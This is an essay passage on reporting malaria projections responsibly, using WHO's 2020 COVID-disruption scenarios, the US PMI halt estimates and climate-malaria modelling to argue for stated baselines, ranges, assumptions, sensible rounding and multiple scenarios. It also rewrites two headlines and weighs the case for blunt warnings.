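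A report of "additional" or "prevented" cases or deaths should state its baseline, because the numbers mean little without it. In WHO's 2020 report, the graphs show the change from a normal 2020, while the summary compares the worst case with 2018. There is more confusion over credit for past successes. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025) has PMI "credited with having helped to save 11.7 million lives". The two-model study of the programme, as summarised by the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), estimates that PMI's own supplies prevented 1.1 million deaths and 379 million cases between 2005 and 2024. The 11.7 million figure is probably an estimate for all malaria control worldwide since 2000, which allAfrica now puts at 15 million deaths prevented. The word "helped" makes the KFF sentence defensible, but a reader who took 11.7 million as the effect of PMI alone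 would overestimate it by a factor of about ten.

Reports of projected cases and deaths should give the central estimate, the range and what the range leaves out. "Up to 166,000" is the top of a 95% interval. If the model is right, there is about a 2.5% chance that the true number is higher, so readers who see only that figure get one of the least likely values. Even the full range can mislead if readers don't know what it excludes. The preprint's interval does not cover what happens if other donors replace some of the supplies, and the climate interval does not cover faster repair of flood damage. Stating what the climate interval excludes would also prepare readers for the slight fall in infection that Carlson and colleagues projected.

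Reports of projected cases and deaths should identify the influential numbers that rest on judgement. None of the news reports on WHO's 2020 scenarios mentions the assumption that effective treatment prevents every malaria death. In the worst scenario, cases grow by 22%, treatment coverage falls from about 46% to 11.5%, and deaths double under that assumption. If treatment prevented only half of the deaths, the formula that Griffin and colleagues used would give a rise of 49%. About half of the projected increase therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured, which the press release could have explained in one sentence.

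**Round to what the evidence supports.** WHO printed 768,588 deaths for its worst scenario, while the interval that Weiss and colleagues later gave for it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 116,000. Rounding to the nearest h adds an error with a standard deviation of about

h / √12,

which is 29,000 if h is 100,000. The two errors together have a standard deviation of about 119,000, so writing "about 800,000" makes the estimate only 3% less precise. The increase over the baseline deserves more digits, because its interval is much narrower. "About 380,000 more deaths" is reasonable. WHO could have printed the three scenarios with cancelled net campaigns and normal treatment as 25,000, 29,000 and 31,000 additional deaths. Rounding the totals to the nearest 100,000 would have made all three look the same.

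Reports of projected deaths are more useful when they give several scenarios. WHO's nine scenarios projected increases in deaths of 7% to 99%, and the press release led with the 99%. Three would have fitted into a paragraph: 7% if countries cancelled their net campaigns and lost a quarter of routine net supplies, 35% if they also lost a quarter of treatment, and 99% if they lost three-quarters of both treatment and routine nets. This would have shown that the worst case was one of several and, if the assumption about treatment was right, which service ministries should protect first.

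**Organizations that publish scenarios should later report which one is unfolding.** WHO's scenarios depended on two things that countries could monitor, the delivery of nets and access to treatment. Updates during 2020 could have compared both with the assumptions. Severe Malaria Observatory's *More malaria cases and deaths in 2020 linked to COVID-19 disruptions* reports that countries averted the worst case, but not which scenario came closest. In August 2026 KFF was still quoting the memo's range of 71,000–166,000 deaths "if PMI was halted permanently". The same fact sheet reports that the government had cancelled many malaria projects, while Congress had continued to appropriate about $805 million a year for PMI and related work. The condition had been partly met, but the fact sheet doesn't point this out.

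### Two headlines rewritten

The Guardian's headline has 14 words. A version of the same length can include a condition and a "could":

> Without faster flood recovery, climate change could add 500,000 African malaria deaths by 2050

The opening paragraph would then supply the rest:

> If malaria control in Africa stays at its current level and nothing speeds up recovery from floods and cyclones, climate change could cause about 500,000 more malaria deaths between 2024 and 2050 than if temperatures stopped rising. This is an increase of 3–4% and assumes a middle path for greenhouse gas emissions. The model's range is 200,000 to 900,000 additional deaths, which leaves out the effects of hunger, conflict and migration.

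The public summaries omit the rates of damage and recovery, so a reporter would have to ask the researchers where those rates came from. That would be the most useful question in the interview.

The Deccan Herald's headline, "18 million additional cases of malaria per year", needs a condition, a central estimate and the right source:

> Ending US malaria programme would mean 15 million more cases in 2025, researchers estimate

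> If the programme's supplies stopped for all of 2025 and nobody replaced them, Africa would have about 15 million more malaria cases (model range 12 to 18 million) and about 110,000 more deaths (70,000 to 170,000) than if the programme ran as planned. A partial or temporary halt would do less harm.

A reporter returning to the story in December 2026 would add that the complete halt did not happen.

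### The case for blunt warnings

Some people who work in public health would find these rules dangerous, because a minister with five minutes to spare will remember one number, and opponents of spending can quote any hedge as a reason to wait while children go without nets. Enrich had little time when he drafted the memo. The freeze on foreign aid had blocked 84% of the $795 million that Congress had appropriated to USAID for malaria for 2024, and the government had just terminated nearly all the contracts his staff needed, so a complete halt was a realistic possibility that week.

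Projections have also prompted action before. During the humanitarian crisis in Borno State, Nigeria, modelling of several possible responses led health workers to give malaria drugs to more than 1.2 million young children in four rounds. WHO credits the campaign with preventing about 10,000 deaths, though this is an estimate. So in 2020 the people who ran WHO's malaria programme had good reason to think a frightening number would help.

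The objection is strongest against vague hedging. In its summary, the Severe Malaria Observatory writes that deaths "could potentially double", where "potentially" adds nothing to "could". The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that verbal hedges like these reduce trust more than a numerical range does. There is also some evidence that explicit uncertainty helps people act. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had participants decide when to treat roads against ice. Those who received the probability of freezing made better decisions, and trusted the forecasts more, than those who received only a temperature. However, salting a road is a much simpler decision than funding a malaria programme, and the participants got feedback that a donor never gets.

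Stating the condition behind a projection is different from hedging it. "If net campaigns stop and clinics lose three-quarters of their medicines, malaria deaths will roughly double" is blunter than "deaths could exceed 700,000", and a minister can see from it what to prevent. Leaving out the condition can discourage action, because the deaths then sound inevitable. When deaths in Africa rose by about 12% in 2020, officials who had named the condition could point to the treatment that had continued, while a bare "700,000" looked like a failed forecast.

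A wide range need not delay a decision either. PMI spent $656 million in 2024. If a year of the programme prevents 107,000 deaths, each death prevented costs about $6,100, with a range from about $4,000 at the highest estimate of deaths prevented to about $9,200 at the lowest. A government that would pay $9,200 to prevent a death can decide without knowing the exact number of deaths prevented. Enrich could have written that even the low estimate was about 70,000 deaths in a year, which is harder to dismiss than "up to 166,000". The upper end matters more to someone like a hospital manager who stocks artesunate for severe malaria, because running out is worse than having some left over.
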